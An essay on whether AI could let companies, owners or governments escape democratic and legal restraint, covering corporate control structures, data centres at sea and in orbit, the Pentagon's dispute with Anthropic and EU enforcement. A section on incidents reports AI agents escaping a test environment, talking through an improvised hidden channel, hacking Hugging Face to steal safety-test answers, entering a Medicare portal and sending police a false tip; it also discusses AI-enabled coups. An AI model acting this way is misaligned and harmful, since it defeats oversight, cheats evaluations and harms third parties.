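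This story is hard to test because elections look much the same when voters are content, whether or not they have any power. One sign of their power would be whether a large majority gets what it wants when AI companies strongly oppose it. In 2025 and 2026, at least, the companies often lost. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

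### Taking power by force

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were slow to act, and legislators got in and voted within hours to end martial law. AI systems doing the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse.

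Their main concern is AI that obeys particular people instead of the law. A head of state could demand such loyalty openly, or a developer could build it in secretly. They also worry that a few people might have sole access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI among the major dangers of rapid progress.

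None of the fallen oligarchs of Russia and China commanded soldiers, but an owner whose company supplied the AI that an army depended on might have something close to command of it. A fortune alone would not be enough, though. The person best placed to abuse military AI is usually whoever already commands the military, so the danger comes at least as much from presidents as from billionaires.

A takeover would also face strong obstacles. Mature democracies almost never have coups, armed forces have good reason to test what they buy, and rival companies, officials and rich people would all lose if one group took over. A person planning a takeover might also not trust the AI. These obstacles would be weaker if governments rushed to adopt military AI, for example because they feared falling behind another country.

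| Argument | Why ordinary people lose power | Must anyone intend it? | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence curse | Investing in them no longer pays | No | Governments and companies that live on AI income |
| Capital matters more | Wages become a small part of income | No | Those who own the most when AI replaces labour, and their heirs |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions can run without them | No | Owners at first, possibly no human in the end |
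| Seizure of power | They can no longer stop a takeover by refusing to help | Yes | A small group of officials or company leaders |

All four arguments assume that AI will replace most human work, including much of the work of governing. A seizure of power also requires a group that is willing to try it and has much more capable AI than anyone else. The other three outcomes could happen even if all rich buyers had equal access to AI, so keeping the AI industry competitive would do less to prevent them.

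### What had changed by December 2026?

Pay and benefits for US employees made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share was below half.

AI cannot explain most of this decline. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) wrote that the US labour share had been falling, and wealth inequality rising, for forty years, and they study older kinds of automation as a possible cause. The labour share is also still much higher than in the world that Trammell and Patel describe. Even if it fell by one percentage point every year, it would take about 20 years to reach 30%.

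In a November 2026 report covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

The report names AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain some of the gap, and its size depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The missing jobs are roughly 1% of US employment, too few to change how much the government depends on workers. But the gap comes from companies not hiring people, not from layoffs. This kind of job loss is hard to resist because people can't strike against a company that never hired them.

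However, AI companies' best publicly available closed models appear to be only months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

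With followers this close, no company seems to be pulling away in the way the first rule in the growth table would predict. But these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally without releasing them, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already do this. A gap of a few months would also matter more if progress became much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

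### Would competition between AI companies help?

Vipra and Korinek warned in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the largest company can spread the training cost over the most customers.

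Goldstein and Salib reply that copying last year's best model is cheap, even if building this year's is expensive. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a better model that cost just over $5 million to train, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At the frontier, each further gain in performance also takes a much larger increase in computing. A company that charged too much would soon lose customers to competitors that had caught up.

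This is a good argument against monopoly in AI models, and the gap of three to six months supports it. It applies less to chips, a market that Goldstein and Salib agree is more concentrated. A free model also does not give everyone equal power, because running a million copies takes the same expensive compute as running a million copies of a closed one.

Competition limits AI companies' profits without restoring anyone else's bargaining power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, about six times today's, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion in profit, a small sum in an economy that size. They suggest that wealth might be more equal in this world than it is now, but they still call the companies "immensely powerful".

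Cheap AI could even speed up workers' loss of leverage, since every employer could afford to replace them. The savings would go partly to consumers as lower prices and partly to owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land, energy or chips. People might become much richer and still be unable to pressure a government by refusing to work.

### Votes and shares

The most direct reply to these arguments is that people do not need wages to vote. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives, tax AI-run businesses and ban AI from critical sectors. Retired people already have great political influence without working, and few American politicians dare to propose cutting their Social Security benefits.

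But retired people live among workers, officials and soldiers who expect the government to obey the law, and who will be old themselves one day. Kapp failed because people like these refused to accept the overthrow of an elected government. If AI did their jobs, an election result would depend more on whether the people controlling the AI chose to respect the vote. Elections could also become too infrequent to keep up with technology. If technology did advance ten times faster, a four-year term would contain forty years' worth of change.

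The vote is strong protection while AI is replacing workers, but less reliable afterwards. Voters in a working democracy could use that period to decide who will own and control the new systems. The 2026 elections suggest that voters can still defeat AI companies on questions they care about.

Governments could also spread ownership, so that people who lose their wages receive income from capital instead. Norway has done something similar with its oil money. But giving people shares in AI companies alone might achieve little if competition works as well as Goldstein and Salib expect. Their four companies would together make $400 billion a year, which is less than $50 for each person in the world. Broad ownership would also have to include land, energy, chips and the many businesses that use AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that a concentrated AI industry has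 larger profits to tax for public benefits but creates other problems through its power, and that if the industry is competitive, governments have to find money elsewhere.

As Hadshar's point about confiscation suggests, shares are also easier to take away than the ability to work. A government or a controlling shareholder can seize or dilute shares, as happened to Yukos's investors, but nobody can take away a person's ability to work except by harming or imprisoning them. A population that lived on dividends would be well off as long as courts and elected governments protected its property, but if that protection ended, it could no longer respond by going on strike.

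## Can an AI company put itself beyond the reach of governments?

People who lived on dividends from AI companies would need governments to remain able to make those companies obey the law. Few others could do so, because hardly anyone inside most frontier AI companies can overrule the leadership.

### Who can overrule the leadership?

| Company | Who has most of the shareholder votes | Who chooses the directors |
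| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No single holder | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic, after its planned share listing | Its seven co-founders, with 50.1% | A trust chooses most, and the founders normally choose the rest |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half in 2025 | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% in 2025 | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, which absorbed the AI company xAI in February 2026 | Elon Musk, with 85.1% before its listing | Musk |

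Google, Meta and SpaceX keep their founders in control by giving them shares with extra votes. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ordinary shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. A founder who owns all the Class B shares could sell 90% of the company and still control it, because those shares carry a majority of the votes whenever they make up more than about 9% of the company (10x > 1 − x, where x is their fraction of all shares).

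Only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he controls those votes. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), investors complained that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. SpaceX's terms also push shareholders' legal disputes into arbitration, according to Wang. At Meta, outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and Zuckerberg's votes have defeated every proposal.

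Anthropic's IPO plan divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that one special share gives the founders 50.1% of general votes, however much stock the company sells. Another lets the trust elect most of the directors, although the trustees have no say in daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

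The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how the trust could be dissolved. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one of them empty this autumn. This left the trust without a majority, since its directors held three of the six occupied seats and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

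OpenAI's leaders have the most formal oversight. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, although it owned 26% of the shares in October 2025. On safety and security, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" (Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*), and a Foundation committee can stop the release of a model. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics of the company. Those nine, who include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are largely supervising themselves.

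The hardest test of any of these arrangements came in November 2023, before OpenAI restructured, when its non-profit board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not enforce its decision without risking the loss of most of the staff.

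Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring. That is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a release that the leadership badly wanted. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a serious public dispute.

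Public officials can enforce some of OpenAI's promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let the company restructure. One was a commitment to stay in California, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The other four companies have made no comparable agreement with a state about who controls them.

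### What a company needs from states

An AI company's most valuable asset, its trained model, is easy to move. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that would fit on a few hard drives and could be in another country within hours. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

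The computing needed to run the model for millions of customers is much harder to move. It takes huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States has restricted exports of such chips since 2022, and its rules can cover chips made abroad with American technology. A company that fled could keep the chips it had, but would fall behind within a few years if it could not buy new ones.

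Large data centres are also hard to hide. One that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, so it needs a grid connection or its own power station, and officials have to approve either one. Police can enter the site, and if it relies on the grid, the utility can cut its power.

Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's share filing, and Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. It can pay the rest only if it keeps selling to customers and raising money from investors, nearly all of whom have to obey some government's laws. The commitments include a $1.25 billion monthly contract for compute from Musk's SpaceX, a direct competitor (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*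 (2026)), and neither company would sign a contract that large without courts to enforce it.

The United States can also put pressure on a company through its banks and staff. A foreign bank that handles payments for a company under US sanctions risks losing access to dollars. In October 2022, Washington barred Americans from helping China make advanced chips, and many American engineers at Chinese chip companies stopped work within days, even though they lived in China.

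These ties give governments leverage only if they are willing to use it. A government that runs its offices on a company's models, or relies on the taxes the company pays, will hurt itself by shutting the company down. Most of the ties are also with the US government. A small country with no chip industry and few data centres can do little to an AI company except fine it, block its products or prosecute anyone from the company who visits.

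### Moving the data centres

An AI company could most easily move to another country that wants its business. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to grow to five gigawatts. Building there avoids American power shortages, planning rules and local referendums, but the chips still need American export licences. The host is also a monarchy whose rulers could take over a data centre with little trouble from the courts, so an American company that moved everything to the Gulf would give up the right to sue its government.

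A special zone like Próspera, in Honduras, would free a company from some of the host country's taxes and building rules. But the company would still depend on foreign chips and customers, and the host's criminal law would still apply to it. A later government could also abolish the zone. Honduras repealed the law that allowed zones like Próspera in 2022, after investors had already put money into it.

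An AI company might try to operate from a ship. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose a country with lenient laws. A ship with no flag has less protection, because any country's navy may board it. Coastal states have full authority within 12 nautical miles of shore and control fixed platforms up to 200 nautical miles out.

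Electricity would be a serious problem for a data centre at sea. The largest container-ship engines produce about 80 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least a dozen of them running constantly, with tankers to supply the fuel. It would also need a fast data link and a port willing to handle repairs.

In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast to Britain from ships anchored just outside its waters. Parliament could not easily ban the ships, so a 1967 law made it a crime for British people to work for the stations, supply them or buy advertising from them. Most stations had closed by the day the law took effect. Radio Caroline carried on with supplies from the Netherlands until 1968, when a Dutch tug company towed its ships away over unpaid bills. An AI company on a ship would also depend on suppliers and customers on land, but on a much larger scale.

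An AI company would depend least on governments if it put its data centres in orbit. Satellites can run on sunlight instead of a power grid, they need no land or planning permission, and police cannot enter them. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Nobody has shown that this would be cheaper than building on the ground, and the chips would be very hard to repair.

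Space law actually ties a company to governments more firmly than the law of the sea does. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967:

- Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise them.
- Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage that the object does to another state or its people.
- Article VIII leaves the state that registers the object with jurisdiction and control over it.

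A later convention defines "launching state". Suppose a company in Luxembourg pays for a data-centre satellite and SpaceX launches it from Florida. The United States is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory, and Luxembourg probably is too if it procured the launch. If debris hits a house in Canada, Canada can claim compensation from either country without proving that anyone was careless. Both remain liable even if the company later sells the satellite to someone in a third country.

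A launching state therefore has good reason to control what is launched. American companies need a US licence even if they launch from abroad. But the treaty mostly covers responsibility and damage, and it does not require a government to regulate what an AI model on board does. A company would have the most freedom if its launching state didn't want to supervise it.

Musk is best placed to try this, because SpaceX has its own rockets, satellites and AI models. But SpaceX launches from American soil, gets much of its revenue from the US government and is incorporated in Texas. For now, companies seem able to choose which governments have power over their compute by moving it, but the American government is hard to exclude.

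### What the Pentagon could and could not do

In 2026 the US government tried to use its power over an AI company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms banned the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the renamed Department of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws these dates from the court's opinion.

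In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. His department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the department had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering whether to seek further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

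The government could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors do the same, but it did not get the terms it wanted. The lost contract was worth just over 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, despite the dispute. A company that depended on military sales would have found it much harder to refuse. The government also has stronger powers it could try, such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. It is unclear whether that law could force a company to drop limits on how customers use its model.

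Anthropic had two independent courts to turn to and won in one of them, whereas Jack Ma had none when Chinese regulators stopped his share sale. Anthropic's case is evidence that an AI company can resist a government, but the company did so with the help of the law and obeyed the rulings, so we can learn little from the case about whether a company could ignore a court.

### How far Europe's powers reach

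Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first big test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked other companies. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment, while Anthropic's had accidentally been left in one that was not closed off. By mid-October the EU's AI Office was looking into both (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December officials were still studying the companies' replies and could open formal investigations this month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing'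 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

A fine alone would not be much of a threat to Anthropic. At its third-quarter pace, a year's sales would be about $67 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 1.5% of the money it has on hand. Losing access to European customers would cost far more. A single country can also threaten to shut a company out of its market. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about a month later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check.

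But the Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This could be a large gap, because companies can do a lot of damage with models they haven't released.

OpenAI's own rules have a similar weakness. In May the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law, and California can penalize the company for breaking it. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework mostly covers models that outsiders use, and that OpenAI faces no such penalty for breaking an older framework that also covers internal models.

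Older laws apply whether or not a model is on sale. In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the Hugging Face hack, and Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken its consumer protection law (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Delaware served its own subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

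### When nobody knows what happened

These powers work only if someone discovers a problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself did not know for some time. About 1,200 of its agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the attorneys general's letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the aim was to steal the answers to a safety test the agents were taking.

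OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. Its staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it, and its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on those tests. The company realized its agents were responsible only about a week after the attack. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and told the police.

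The Australian government waited much longer to be told of a breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency that runs it on 10 September, 84 days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman and said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

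Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police had treated the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable.

The Pennsylvania and Australia cases mostly show governments that lacked information, not AI companies that are already beyond their reach. Pennsylvania has full legal power over a company that sends its police false information, and Australia has laws against breaking into government computers, although it would be harder for Australia to enforce them against a company in San Francisco. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the government knew exactly what Anthropic's terms were, and the argument was only about what the government could lawfully do.

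If a company discloses an incident late because it chose to keep quiet, a legal reporting deadline with a large enough penalty should help. But the company may not have known about the incident, and a deadline that starts when it finds out would not help with that. The late disclosure of the Hugging Face hack was at least partly a failure to notice. A company that runs thousands of agents at once will produce far more activity than its staff can read, so this problem could get worse even if every company is honest.

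Governments may have even less chance of noticing such incidents themselves. Hugging Face, a technology company, spotted an attack that involved more than 17,000 separate actions, but the Philadelphia police received a single message that looked like ordinary junk and gave them no reason to subpoena Anthropic.

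## Would private rule with AI be more dangerous than a state with the same AI?

Alabama could subpoena OpenAI because the company does not control the state's government. If an AI company's owner governed a territory, the same person would control the company, the police investigating it and the courts hearing cases against it.

No such territory exists. Próspera comes closest, but it has few residents and leaves criminal law to Honduras. The following case and its numbers are therefore invented.

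A country charters a zone, and 100,000 people move in. One person owns the land, the homes and the company that runs the zone. AI systems patrol the streets, decide legal disputes and issue permits. Together, AI systems and robots do 90% of the productive work. About 2,000 residents maintain the machines. Most of the others live on $15,000 a year from the owner, who can stop paying them. The zone has its own data centre but buys its chips abroad.

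### What would restrain the owner?

Elections would not constrain the owner, because the charter lets the owner appoint most of the governing council. Companies governed territories without elections long before AI. But AI would make such rule harder to change, because residents who demanded a vote would have little to bargain with.

AI judges might serve residents well in everyday disputes. Someone with a $500 claim against a neighbour could get a ruling in minutes from a judge that would not take a bribe. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could improve record-keeping and reduce corruption, depending on whether it supports human oversight or replaces it. But an AI judge would be little help against the owner, who chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it after an unwelcome ruling. Residents would need a right of appeal to a court outside the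 zone, and someone other than the owner to enforce that court's decisions.

An American city of this size has roughly 240 police officers. If its mayor ordered them to evict 500 critics, many would have to cooperate. Some would know the people they were evicting, whereas AI police would have no relatives in the zone. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways that relying on human police and soldiers restrains a government. They can refuse particular orders, and a ruler who badly mistreats the communities they come from may lose their support altogether.

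*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow the kind of disobedience humans show. A developer could try to train police AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such training might restrain the owner if an outside company supplied the AI and could withdraw it, much as Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But an owner who had built the model, or downloaded an open-weight one, could retrain it to obey.

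Strikes would lose most of their force, except among the 2,000 technicians, who could bring the zone to a halt.

Being able to leave would also protect residents less than it does in an ordinary company town. Suppose each resident pays the owner $10,000 a year in rent and fees and uses services that cost the owner $4,000. A resident with an outside income brings in $6,000 of profit, so the owner has a reason to keep that person happy. A resident who lives on the $15,000 payment costs the owner a net $9,000 a year. The owner saves money when that resident leaves, so threatening to leave gives the resident no bargaining power. The resident would also need another country to let them in.

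Outside states are the restraint most likely to survive. The host country could send in its own police, and countries that control the supply of chips could stop selling to the zone. But they might not want to. The host may rely on the zone's taxes, or face a huge claim under an investment treaty, as Honduras does. Export controls can also change with an election, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives Washington's reversal on model weights as an example.

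### What would residents risk?

Suppose a resident writes a newsletter criticising the owner, and the owner cancels the writer's lease. The owner makes the rules, so the cancellation breaks none of them. This power is arbitrary, and it can do harm even if the owner never uses it, as when a writer deletes a paragraph to be safe. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who depend on someone else's goodwill are unfree even when that person is kind.

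The owner could also stop the writer's $15,000. In most places, someone who loses one income can look for another, but here one person owns nearly everything productive. People could also lose their income under predictable rules, for example if the charter ended everyone's payments at 70.

Surveillance would be cheap. East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 people, and the same ratio would give this zone about 550. If an AI worker cost $1 an hour, the owner could have one spend an hour a day reviewing each resident's messages, purchases and camera footage for $36.5 million a year, or $365 per resident. This might let the owner find out about a protest before it started.

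The gravest risk is a government that nobody can ever change. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI-backed rule might last, besides the weakness of strikes. People would have no force to match the regime's. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. And if one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign power could bring it down. The zone's owner might have all of these advantages except control of the world, so the host country could still end the owner's rule.

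80,000 Hours also gives reasons why such a future might turn out all right. AI could make everyone rich, if the rulers allowed it, and a completely secure ruler would have less reason to censor or torture people, which rulers do partly to stay in power. That is a fair point about motives, but such a ruler would also face no consequences for cruelty that came from spite or fanaticism.

### What if a government had the same AI?

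The table compares the zone with two national governments that use AI in the same way.

| Restraint | Owner's zone | Elected government | Autocracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | None that bind the owner | Work if whoever controls the AI accepts the result | None, or rigged |
| Courts | Only those outside the zone | Work if the government obeys them | Already under the ruler |
| Officials who refuse orders | Almost none left | Far fewer | Far fewer |
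| Strikes | Weak, except by technicians | Weak, except by technicians | Weak, and often illegal |
| Leaving | Possible, but costs the owner little | Possible, but costs the government little | The ruler can close the border |
| Outside states | Strong, if they want to act | Weak against a large country | Weak against a large country |

AI would remove one of the few restraints that autocrats still face, which is the risk that their own soldiers will turn against them. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during mass protests, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell from power after 24 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a dictator with a completely loyal force of drones and robots could suppress uprisings. Other countries would also find it much harder to stop an autocrat with an army and a large population than the owner of one zone.

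An elected government starts from a much better position because voters can remove it. But it commands far more force than the zone's owner, and AI could help a leader stay in office after losing an election.

Suppose 2% of elections are followed by an illegal attempt to keep power, and 10% of these attempts succeed because soldiers and officials usually refuse to help. Over a century of four-year terms, the chance of at least one success is about 5%. If AI soldiers and officials raised the success rate to 60%, the chance would be about 26%. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate how much a democracy may rely on people refusing orders. Spain and Chile both became democracies again after long dictatorships. If AI made such recoveries impossible, a single successful attempt would end democracy permanently.

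Private rule would therefore be more dangerous than an elected government with the same AI, if voters could still remove that government. It would be about as bad as an autocracy for the people living under it, but a large autocracy would be more dangerous to the world.

### Does private wealth protect freedom?

Defenders of private wealth would object that they support an economy with many owners, not a zone with one. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that competitive capitalism keeps economic power separate from political power, so people who upset the government can still earn a living and find backers. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) summarises the argument as "there's always someone else to appeal to" under capitalism. One of Friedman's examples was the Hollywood blacklist. Studios refused to hire writers they suspected of communism,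 but some producers wanted good scripts and bought their scripts anyway. The blacklisted writer Dalton Trumbo won an Academy Award under a false name.

Friedrich Hayek made a similar case in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). In a passage reproduced by FEE (2015), he argued that a millionaire who employs him has much less power over him than the smallest bureaucrat who wields the coercive power of the state. He also thought that dividing power among competitors reduces the total.

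This is a strong argument against letting a government control all the AI, but it also counts against the zone, where the millionaire runs the police. Wikipedia's article on *The Road to Serfdom* quotes a saying Hayek repeated, that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation." A private owner who was the only employer would pose the same danger.

In Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman calls capitalism necessary but not sufficient for freedom. In an extract on Barnes & Noble's website, he acknowledges that some unfree countries had mostly private economies, but claims that private property provided some check on the state even in tsarist Russia. With AI, that check would depend on how many independent owners had enough compute to matter. If the same three companies ran most workplaces, banks and news services, someone all three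 rejected would have nobody else to appeal to.

Critics of private power reply that only public power can be held accountable to everyone. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that rich people can outbid everyone else for political influence, whatever their intentions, and that collective action is the only effective protection. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticizes essays in which heads of AI companies present the technology as a private achievement important enough to justify private authority over how society governs it. A state that claimed such authority would at least have some formal accountability. Voters can help remove a president without owning anything, but the zone's residents would have to buy the zone to remove its owner.

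The weakness of this argument is that governments often don't answer to their people. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Even a well-run democracy may do little for a dissident whom most voters dislike, who is also the person most in need of the alternative employers and backers Friedman described. A free society probably needs both elections, which mainly protect majorities from their rulers, and dispersed wealth, which can also protect unpopular minorities.

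In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a similar arrangement, in which the public, the state, businesses and AI systems all check one another. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it needs a system of government that can divide power.

### What if the state and the company merge?

Both sides' arguments fail if the government and the owners stop opposing each other. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give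 Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails.

In this story, officials rely on Apex's own models to judge whether Apex is too powerful, and acting against the company would threaten the government's revenue. Apex has little reason to resist the government the way Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, because it helps make the government's decisions. A citizen who objects can't turn to either the state or the company for protection from the other.

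But besides a powerful company, the story requires that Apex's models secretly favour Apex, that nobody can detect this, and that ordinary people get their advice from the same few companies. Today, a suspicious legislator could check Apex's forecasts with a rival's model or an open-weight model that is only a few months behind.

Ties far short of a merger could still weaken oversight. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A government with a similar stake in an AI company would lose money if it punished that company. AI companies could also use their own technology against their critics. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites one case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

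*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a private company, possibly working with government agencies, would build the first superintelligent AI, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Stronger government control of AI companies would not necessarily solve this because, as 80,000 Hours points out, it could stop company leaders from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

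### What do experts expect?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years.

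| Rating of power centralisation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 (the highest for any risk was 3.49) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 18% |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk | 11% |
| Specialists in any field who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% (only weapons and cyberattacks got more, with 26.8%) |

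The category behind the 18% also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits and did not separate companies from governments. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a private dictatorship, and readers cannot tell from the ratings whether the specialists fear companies or governments more.

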